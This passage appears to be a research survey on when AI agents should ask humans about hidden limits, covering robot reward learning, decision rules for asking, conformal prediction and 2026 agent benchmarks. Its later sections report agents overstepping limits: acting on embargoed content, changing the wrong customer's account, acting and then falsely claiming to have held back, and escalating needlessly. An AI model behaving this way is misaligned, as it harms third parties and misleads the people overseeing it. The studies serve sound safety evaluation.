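*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) compared permission, correction and demonstration in two simulated tasks. A robot pushing a box across a room could dirty a rug, and a car driving fast through puddles could splash pedestrians. A program that knew the true penalties gave the answers. The agent learned a penalty for each kind of damage, then reduced the damage as far as it could without slowing its task beyond a set allowance, so the study concerns harm that people might tolerate rather than hard limits.

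Correction needed the fewest answers. Permission questions about randomly chosen actions greatly reduced the damage after 500 answers. When the answerer objected only to severe damage, the robot kept causing mild damage. Even many demonstrations didn't always bring the damage to its lowest level. The robot compared each demonstration with its own plan, so it learned nothing about places the demonstrator never visited.

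The form that needs the fewest answers isn't necessarily the easiest for the person. Correction requires somebody to watch the robot constantly. It can also teach the robot limits that nobody set, because the robot in this study treated every action except the one it was corrected to as wrong. If a person steers it left around a rug, it treats going right as forbidden too. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction more weakly, as a change that makes a run better than before, so the new run may still break the limit.

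No form of answer helps if the robot's model leaves out the relevant feature. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the model, the robot couldn't connect the objections with the rug, and it learned less well.

Each permission question is easy to answer, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a robot needs more yes-or-no ratings than it would richer answers. People may also find it hard to judge a single action without knowing what the robot will do next.

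Comparisons have a different weakness. The usual model assumes that the person chooses run A over run B with probability

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

where R is the person's total reward for a run. If both runs cross the rug once, the same penalty for crossing appears in R(A) and R(B) and cancels out, however large it is. The answer then reveals nothing about the rug. The person needs to be able to reply "neither", an option that Vendrov and colleagues mention for their own questions.

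Comparisons work better when the two runs differ in whatever the robot is unsure about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with demonstrations in which the teacher paid attention to some features and neglected others. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget about the distance to a person. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about the person, and ignores irrelevant objects. It then chooses the comparisons whose answers it expects to be most informative, which here are pairs of runs that differ in their distance from the person. It can also tell the user which feature to look at.

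In simulation, this improved the reward of the learned behaviour by an average of 13% over a standard method after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, both the better questions and the explanations helped, but some participants disliked having to concentrate on one feature. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations stopped helping after a few questions. The answers showed how much the neglected feature mattered on its own, but not how to balance it against the others.

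Merker and colleagues also compared the workload with that of 12 people in an earlier study who gave demonstrations by moving a robot arm. The demonstrators rated the physical demand at 31.7, while the people answering comparisons rated it at 3.8. Overall workload was 24.2 for demonstrations and 17.4 for comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance.

A robot can also ask questions in more than one form. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot chooses both where to ask and in what form. It favours forms that people are likely to answer, that take them little effort, and whose past answers closely match what it has learned. A bonus for rarely used forms keeps it from settling on one too early. In four simulated tasks, this method did about as well as the alternatives or better.

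The results also suggest that no fixed order of demonstrations and corrections is best for every task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot had to push a box around hazards, but after them when it had to avoid vases. The experiments assumed immediate and accurate answers, so they don't show how well the method works with people who are tired or distracted.

Sometimes the most useful reply is a physical change to the room. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person can correct a robot by changing its surroundings instead of moving the robot. The owner of box b1 might pick it up, which clears the route without giving the robot permission to touch the box.

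### Asking for a demonstration in the right place

A demonstration is most useful when it passes close to the limit. In the earlier room with the rug, a second demonstration showed that the robot had wrongly marked four squares of bare floor as forbidden. The robot could have got this evidence by asking the owner to steer from b1 to d1, because the shortest way around the rug passes through all four squares.

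Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate the choice of start and goal. Their method uses a Gaussian process, which gives a best estimate of the limit at every point and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It learns from the places where a demonstrator seems to have pressed against the boundary, and repeats these steps:

1. It draws several plausible boundaries that fit the demonstrations so far.
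2. On each boundary, it finds the point where it is least certain.
3. It chooses a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them is likely to touch the boundary near that point.
4. It requests that demonstration and updates its estimate.

The third step depends on the boundary's shape. If the forbidden region bulges outwards, the start and goal should lie on opposite sides of the bulge, so the path has to bend around it. If the boundary curves inwards, the method searches at right angles to that direction. The true shape is unknown, so the method makes both kinds of request.

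The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They measured accuracy as the share of sampled points that the method correctly classified as allowed or forbidden.

| Simulated robot and limit | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first limit | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second limit | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third limit | 99.56% | 94.92% |
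| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped limit | 99.19% | 94.23% |

The differences look small because most points are far from any boundary and easy to classify. For the quadcopter, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. In the unicycle tests, the improvement was mainly near the boundaries, where accuracy matters most. The method also made fewer errors with a seven-jointed arm, both simulated and real, but the researchers gave no accuracy figure for the arm because the space of joint positions was too large to sample well.

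In the algorithm, a planner that knows the limit produces each requested demonstration. A person would find some of these requests awkward. The method only requires an estimated chance, in some cases as low as 30%, that a start or goal is allowed, so it could ask someone to begin in a forbidden place. The person also has to be present to give a demonstration, so the owner of a taped box could answer a message about it from another city but couldn't show the robot how to get past it.

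## When asking costs less than guessing

Even a well-chosen question takes somebody's time and can delay the task, so an agent also has to decide whether to ask at all. It could instead act on a guess, or abstain (leave the action undone).

### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that an action is forbidden. The action is worth B points if it is allowed and does a net harm of H if it is forbidden. An answer costs c, and for now every answer is correct. An agent that asks will act only after a yes, so its choices have these expected values:

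$$\text{act: }(1-p)B-pH\qquad\text{abstain: }0\qquad\text{ask: }(1-p)B-c$$

Acting and asking bring the same expected benefit, but acting carries an expected harm of pH, while asking costs c. Asking therefore beats acting when pH > c, and it beats abstaining when (1 − p)B > c. If B is 5, H is 100 and c is 1, the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.01 and 0.8.

| Chance that the action is forbidden | Act | Abstain | Ask | Best choice |
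|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.48 | 0 | 3.98 | Act |
| 5% | −0.25 | 0 | 3.75 | Ask |
| 50% | −47.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Ask |
| 90% | −89.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Abstain |

An agent that couldn't ask would act whenever p was below B/(B + H), which is 4.8% here. An answer is most valuable when p equals that threshold, where it is worth BH/(B + H), or 4.76 points. If asking loses more points than that, the agent should never ask.

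In the earlier office example, the robot moved an untaped box to avoid a 4-point detour, despite a 2% chance that a strict owner would lose 100 points. Moving a strict owner's box does a net harm of 96 points, so asking first prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 96 = 1.92 points. The robot should therefore ask if doing so loses only 1 point.

One answer may also settle several decisions. If it settles ten with the same stakes, the range widens to between 0.001 and 0.98.

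### When the answer may be wrong

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the action is allowed. If the agent follows the answer, asking is worth

$$(1-p)(1-e)B-p\,e\,H-c$$

The range in which asking is the best choice then shrinks quickly.

| Wrong answers | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|
| None | 1% and 80% |
| 5% | 1.3% and 38% |
| 10% | 1.7% and 24% |
| 20% | 2.5% and 12.5% |
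| 30% | 3.5% and 7.5% |
| 40% | Never |

The upper limit falls fastest because a mistaken yes loses the agent 100 points and a mistaken no only 5. When p is 50%, a yes from someone who is wrong 5% of the time still leaves a 5% chance that the action is forbidden. The agent should act only if that chance is below 4.8%, so it should abstain whatever the answer and has no reason to ask.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a simpler version for an assistant judging whether a statement about its user's preferences is genuine. Each wrong judgement carries a penalty of 1, so the assistant should ask when the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer is less than the error rate without asking. If the penalty for asking is 0.05 and 5% of answers are wrong, the assistant should ask only if it would otherwise be wrong more than 10% of the time.

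Even simulated users sometimes give answers that conflict with the task. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, 9% of the users' answers did. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

### When one person pays for the question and another for the mistake

The rule adds up points without regard to who loses them. Suppose the principal loses c by answering the question, while the owner of a box stands to lose H. An agent that counts only its principal's losses will treat pH as zero and never ask, however likely the owner is to object.

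If the principal would have to pay 5% of the damage, the agent counts H as 5 and asks only when p is above 0.2. Just below that point, it acts without asking, and the owner loses nearly 20 points on average so that the principal can save 1. Making the principal pay for all the damage would restore the original range.

The opposite problem arises when the owner answers the questions. An agent that counts the harm but not the owner's time will ask even when p is 0.9. The principal gains half a point on average from the question, but the owner loses 1 point by answering it. If the box stands in a busy corridor, every passing robot might ask the box's owner the same question.

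The agent could ask the principal instead of bothering the owner, but a principal who wants the corridor cleared has a reason to say yes, so the answer is more likely to be a mistaken yes, which loses 100 points.

### How a robot can tell when to ask

Many robots now plan with language models, whose stated confidence is a poor guide to p. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of options containing the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has more than one option, the robot asks for help. This limits how often the robot goes wrong over many tasks, but doesn't estimate p for each action.

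Their example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot takes these steps:

1. The language model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks one of the five, and the program records the probability it gives to each.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
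4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses from the remaining options, or stops the robot if none is right.

The threshold comes from N practice scenes in which somebody has marked the right option. Let f be the probability that the model gave to the right option in a scene, and ε the failure rate that the user will accept. The program ranks the values of 1 − f from smallest to largest and takes

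$$\hat q=\text{the value in place }\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. It then keeps options with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

With 19 practice scenes and an ε of 0.1, q̂ is the 18th smallest value. If a new scene comes from the same source as the practice scenes, its value is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 18 90% of the time. If q̂ is 0.7, the threshold is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. When it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot heats it without asking.

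The guarantee holds even with a poor model. A worse model gives right options lower probabilities, which lowers the threshold and leaves more options above it, so the robot asks more often. For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole runs, using the lowest probability that the right option received at any step. Labeling their 400 practice examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for longer tasks. They also adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the practice sets they could have drawn.

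Two tests with real robots compared this method with one that adds the most probable options until their raw probabilities sum to a chosen threshold. The threshold was set so that both methods would plan equally well.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food by preference | Conformal prediction | 76% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food by preference | Adding up probabilities | 76% | 72% of steps |
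| Sorting food by preference | Never asking | 41% | 0% |
| Tidying an office kitchen | Conformal prediction | 87% | 67% of tasks |
| Tidying an office kitchen | Adding up probabilities | 87% | 81% of tasks |
| Tidying an office kitchen | Never asking | 62% | 0% |

Across all experiments, the method reduced the help needed by 10 to 24% compared with the alternatives. But the food-sorting robot still asked for help at least once in 92% of its runs. The researchers also tested the method with the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of the kitchen robot's language model, without running the robot. The method still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

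The guarantee assumes that the robot describes the scene correctly, that it can carry out its plan, and that people answer correctly. It also holds only on average. Suppose one scene in ten contains somebody's keepsake, and the robot mishandles every keepsake without asking but makes no other mistakes. It succeeds 90% of the time, which satisfies a guarantee of 85%. This is a serious weakness for hidden limits, because the robot's success with cups doesn't help the keepsake's owner. The practice set would need to include enough keepsakes to set a separate threshold for them.

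Later researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions and use the method for other tasks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to leave fewer options, and its robots asked for less help than those using earlier methods. *ENCP* (2026) adapts conformal prediction to robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building. In *DROM* (2026), a robot arm treated a single remaining option as a sign of confidence. For 20% of the requests that needed several skills, only one skill remained, so the robot mistook these requests for simple ones.

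### Whether an agent can learn to stop asking

A robot that keeps the answers it gets should need fewer of them over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, investigate when it can safely do so. In their model, an agent faces T situations in turn. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, and μ is the chance that an action avoids one. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T situations safely, minus its own:

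$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here x is the situation, m(x) is the mentor's action, and y is the agent's action. The agent never sees μ, so it can learn only by asking.

The first theorem shows that if the agent asks in a shrinking share of situations, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. In general, then, an agent must keep asking or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would.

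The proof uses a world with too many separate rules to learn. Suppose the agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions. The situations fall into 10,000 groups, and in each group only one of two actions is safe. An answer about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has no information about at least 9,000 groups and guesses wrongly in about 450,000 situations. Each wrong guess has only a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe on average, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 450,000 is about 1 in 77,000.

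The second theorem covers mentors whose policies are learnable. Roughly, this means the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is too limited to fit every possible pattern of answers. A policy that forbids moving any box above a certain weight is learnable because each answer narrows down the weight limit, while a policy with an unrelated rule for every box is not.

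For learnable policies, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero as T grows. It keeps mistakes rare by giving each candidate policy a weight and lowering the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever the current situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. Asking about these unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small.

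The agent may need a very long time to become independent. If one number describes each situation, halving the bound on the rate of asking takes about 64 times as many situations, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With five numbers, it takes about four million times as many.

The theorem also assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with any extra risk at most proportional to the difference between the situations. This is reasonable for a surgeon supervising a surgical robot, but it can fail when a limit is hidden. Suppose two boxes look identical to a robot, but only one holds glass. If the robot learns that it may move the one without glass, it will move the other without asking. In the theorem, the mentor's action depends only on what the agent can observe, but the owner of the glass relies on information the robot doesn't have. The robot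 could treat each box's identity as part of the situation, but then every new box would be unfamiliar and it would have to ask about each one.

The agent's performance is also measured against the mentor's, so a careless mentor makes the guarantee worth little.

In that model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and it faces the same situations as the mentor whatever it does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also seek reward and whose actions can permanently change what they face next. In its example, one of two unlabelled actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has only one attempt, so it can't find out which is which by experiment, but a mentor can show it.

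A new proof shows that with a learnable mentor, the agent's average shortfall per step against the mentor falls to zero, and so does its rate of asking. Earlier results required a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. The new proof allows infinitely many states, but it still relies on the assumption about similar situations and requires a mentor who is available at every step.

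### Several agents and one person

A mentor who supervises several agents may not be free when one of them has a question. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, run at least three agents at once at some point each week. For an agent in that position, the drawbacks of asking include the delay to the other agents.

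Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the latest delivery date a manager will accept. In each period, an agent can search old records for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also ask a person who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. The agent can keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself.

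Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If ρ is the chance that the records contain the answer and α the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

$$q(k)=\frac{\rho\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-\rho+\rho(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With ρ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, this is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth. In one example with these values, an agent with no other work asks at once if the penalty for notifying the person is 1.5 points or less. If the penalty is 8 points, the agent searches three times first.

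An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner. If a purchasing agent still has prices to compare, it can compare them while it waits for a reply, whereas searching would take time away from that work. An agent that has finished everything else loses nothing by searching first. In one example, adding one unit of work makes asking first the best choice, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily wasting people's time.

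The person should consider all the waiting questions when deciding which to answer first. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives whose answer only the person can give, they should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer while the person moves on to the third.

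Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too long, so Wang and colleagues calculate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and add up these costs. In tests on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's costs averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible and 18 to 31% below those of three common rules.

| Common rule | Average saving of the new policy |
|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18% |
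| Always ask, in random order | 31% |
| Search once, then ask | 29% |

The policy needs estimates of how often the person is available and how often searches succeed. When the researchers underestimated availability by 20 percentage points, the policy's costs averaged less than 1% above the optimum, but were 10% above it in the worst case.

In another test, a language model carried out purchasing tasks while a scripted person answered its questions. The model chose the right supplier every time under every policy, so differences in cost came only from when agents searched and asked. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the new policy cost 11% less than one that ignored the other agents, although the saving varied greatly between the ten sets of tasks.

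In this model, an agent never acts on a guess. If its question waits at the back of the queue, the principal's task is late but nobody's box gets broken. A real system might let agents go ahead without an answer after a wait. This would be especially likely to happen with questions about other people's limits, because a queue ordered by urgency to the principal would often leave them until last.

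### Early and late answers

An answer can also arrive after the agent has done much of the work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. They tested four language models in more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

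| Missing information | Given at the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in tasks with online tools | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Data source, in tasks with online tools | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, in code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Limit, in code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tasks with online tools, an agent that learned its goal late did no better than one that never learned it. A late answer about a data source was worse than none. But late answers about limits still helped in code repair, which contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' abstract that any answer after the midpoint does more harm than never asking.

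The evidence on limits is thin, coming from 31 combinations of task and model in code repair. In the tasks with online tools, knowing the limit from the start made no difference. In a third set, made up of office tasks, no agent succeeded when a limit was missing.

The scores also measure whether the agent finished its task, which matters mostly to the principal. A programmer can rewrite code that breaks a rule, so an answer is still useful when the work is 90% done. But an answer doesn't help the owner of the glass if it arrives after the robot has dropped the box, even if the robot has done only 10% of its work. An agent should therefore ask before the first action that could break the limit, and earlier if it has other work to do while it waits.

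In another 300 sessions, the models could ask at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may time their questions differently.

### How often deployed agents ask, and what people answer

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%).

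In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This suggests that H is small for most actions and that most don't justify a question. But a language model made these classifications, and reversible actions can break limits too.

Records from outside the company suggest that agents rarely stop to ask questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers, most of whom used Claude Code. Users interrupted the agents in 4.5% of turns and objected to their work in 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can ask more often than people interrupt it and still ask rarely. The programmers had all agreed to make their sessions public, so they may not be typical.

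People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, which works only if they notice a problem before the agent has done lasting harm.

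Approval in advance may not protect much either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks each received one request to run an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

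To apply the basic rule to these figures, suppose a person approves 86.4% of forbidden actions and every allowed one. With B at 5, H at 100 and c at 1, asking is never the best choice, whatever the value of p. If c is only 0.05 points for a click, asking is best when p is between 0.4% and 5.4%. After 50 requests, the range narrows to between 1% and 5%. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people may be more careful in real work. But the decline within a session suggests that each question has a further drawback, because it makes later answers less reliable.

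Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests about single commands. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety. Still, an agent may get a more considered answer by asking once about a whole plan than by asking about each of its steps.

Anthropic has responded by asking users for approval less often. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have by default used a second program to check each action. The program blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and Claude Code then looks for a safer way or asks the user. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of those with the automatic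 check and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users mostly chose their own mode during that period, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

When the program does pass a decision on, the decision goes to the person running the agent. If the command would delete a shared folder, the colleagues whose files are in it are not asked.

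## How language-model agents treat limits nobody told them

An agent has to notice that those colleagues might object before it can ask them about their files. Nothing in the conversation will point to them, since the user wants the folder deleted and the tool will report success. An agent that notices can search for more information, ask, or stop, while one that doesn't will guess, often without any sign that it has guessed. Several studies from 2026 measured which of these things language-model agents do. Most tested limits that the agent could find by looking, and only some involved a person outside the conversation.

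### Acting and holding back

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail of the instruction, the data or the tools. The agent should go ahead with one task, but the changed detail makes that wrong in the other, so there it should refuse or ask. The tasks are paired because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of tasks it should refuse. For example, an agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the second task of the pair, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

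An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The researchers ran 17 models on the benchmark's 263 pairs. On average, the models failed 19% of the tasks they should have done and 41% of those they should have left alone.

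| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should hold back | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

On the tasks that called for action, Gemini 3 Flash did better than both leaders. But it came fourth from last on the pairs because it also acted when it shouldn't have.

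If completing tasks and holding back were unrelated skills, the average model would pass about 0.806 × 0.591 = 48% of the pairs, which is close to the actual figure. Liu and colleagues found that a model that completed one task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. Restraint can therefore improve between models, but getting better at tasks doesn't guarantee it.

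When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the models' failures came after a tool had already returned that information. For example, GPT-5.4 read out a label saying "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content, despite the embargo being a limit held by someone else. The models were also no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report.

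The 41% error rate overstates the damage, though. Of the runs in which an agent should have held back, the researchers classified 17.8% as cases where it took no harmful action but didn't explain that anything was wrong. In 19.7% the agent went ahead, and in another 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have held back, which is worse for anyone relying on its report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

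Most of these tasks involve problems for the user, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, already have successors. The next study covers some of those successors, and in its main test the person at risk is not part of the conversation.

### A second customer in the records

Zhao and colleagues, whose hidden second customer appeared in the first section, set a standard for when an agent may act. Every assumption behind the action must meet one of three conditions:

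1. What the agent has observed shows that the assumption is true.
2. The user has settled it in answer to a question.
3. The agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone.

This applies no matter how unlikely a second customer is, so it is stricter than the last section's approach of weighing the burden of asking against the expected harm.

In their first experiment, a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva, or makes one of 15 similar requests. The researchers varied what the agent's search returned. The table shows how often the agents went ahead. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

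| What the search returns | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

Many earlier models acted even though the search results showed that a second record existed. The newest models always opened the second record when the results included it in their count, and then never acted. More reasoning seems to help. Raising the reasoning effort of the model gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from under 10% to over 90%.

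But when nothing indicated a second record, the newest models acted about as often as when there was only one. The bound from the first section predicts this. A general note that other records may match isn't a complete fix, because it also stopped the newest models when the record was the only one.

A user's false claim can make the problem worse. When the user said that a folder was empty but its record showed one file, earlier models acted on the request in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user said nothing about the contents. They had evidently checked the claim. But when the user said that only one reservation matched and the search returned a count of two, they acted in 78% of runs, compared with 65% without the claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models check a claim about the record they are about to change, but trust a claim about any other record unless they can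 see that record. This is risky when limits are hidden, because the other record may belong to the person who would object.

Few of the earlier models met the third condition. When 13 of them had a tool for undoing the action, the ones that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted when the search counted a second record, 11 mentioned the doubt to the user in at most half of those runs.

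The second experiment used tau-bench, a standard test in which agents serve simulated customers. The researchers took 87 retail tasks and, for each customer making a request, added a namesake with the same zip code. The benchmark's search returns whichever customer comes first in the database. When the namesake came first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning it, and revealed some of the namesake's data in more than nine out of ten. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

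The researchers then compared four versions of the search. The figures below are for the earlier models serving users who could give their own street address. Each figure is an average over both orders of the two customers, so the result in the first row is half as bad as when the namesake comes first.

| Search | Wrong account changed | Namesake's data revealed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
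| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with part of the street masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the user's street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Showing every match let the agents compare the two customers, but they had to read both profiles and then repeated details from the wrong one. Masking hid the house number but not the street name. When the agents read out the choices to the user, they named the namesake's street in nearly two thirds of the relevant conversations. The last version checked the street on the server and never showed the agents a candidate that failed the check. With this version, the agents completed about as many tasks as they had with no namesake (66.0%).

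The two zeros in the last row follow from the design if the user is truthful. Anyone who knows the namesake's street would still gain access, so a real shop would also need proper authentication.

Asking the user may not identify the right account, because the answer can fit more than one. Two thirds of the original task instructions contained only a name and a zip code, which both customers shared. In these retail tests, two of the newest models made 14 changes after questioning whether they had the right account. Ten of those changes followed an answer that could not identify the account, and none followed an answer that did.

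The one-in-four rate is for a collision that the researchers constructed, and real collisions of this kind are probably rare. The researchers also used a language model to classify 418 search tools, most of them for real use and some from benchmarks. About two in five of the real tools that limit how many results they return don't indicate that more exist. But nearly all of those return at least ten records, so both customers would appear. The danger is greater for a common name with dozens of matches, or for any search that returns only the best match.

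### Requests that harm someone downstream

Sometimes an agent can see that a request affects other people and must decide whether that is reason enough to refuse. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) uses 600 situations from public reports on aviation accidents, emergencies and similar events. In each, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the agent must cooperate, refuse, or escalate to a higher authority. The correct response depends on whether the request breaks a rule, would cause hidden harm later, or needs somebody's approval. Each request comes in four wordings, one neutral and three that apply pressure through urgency, authority or what others are doing.

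Eight models were tested in three arrangements. In the first, a single agent decides alone. In the second, the agent first gets advice from a specialist that considers rules, hidden harm and oversight together. In the third, three specialists each consider one of these and discuss any disagreement before the agent decides. The table gives needless escalations as a share of the cases in which the agent should have cooperated or refused. The last column shows how often cooperating was the right choice when a model cooperated, averaged across models.

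| Arrangement | Right decisions | Needless escalations | Cooperation that was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 59.1% | 3.8% | 64% |
| One specialist advises | 59.9% | 15.8% | 79% |
| Three specialists advise | 55.5% | 28.3% | 84% |

Sheshanarayana and Magar emphasise that escalations rose more than sevenfold. They found that the final agent often gave a single specialist recommending escalation more weight than the other two. Mistral Small, for instance, followed 69.8% of lone recommendations to escalate and 0.2% of lone recommendations to cooperate. Decisions also became less stable under pressure. A single agent gave the same answer to all four wordings in 84% of situations, compared with 73% for the agent with three specialists.

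People downstream might see the result differently. With one agent, 36% of the requests it went along with should have been refused or escalated. With three specialists, that fell to 16%, but supervisors had to handle the extra escalations. A single specialist achieved most of the improvement with little more than half as many needless escalations as three, so it looks like the better compromise.

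This benchmark tests agents' judgment more than their ability to notice who is at risk, because the description of each situation includes that information. The agents also couldn't ask questions or look anything up. The strongest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so current models may well do better.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a live trial in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had access to email and files. The agents repeatedly misjudged people's intentions, authority and ownership.

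### What outcome scores miss

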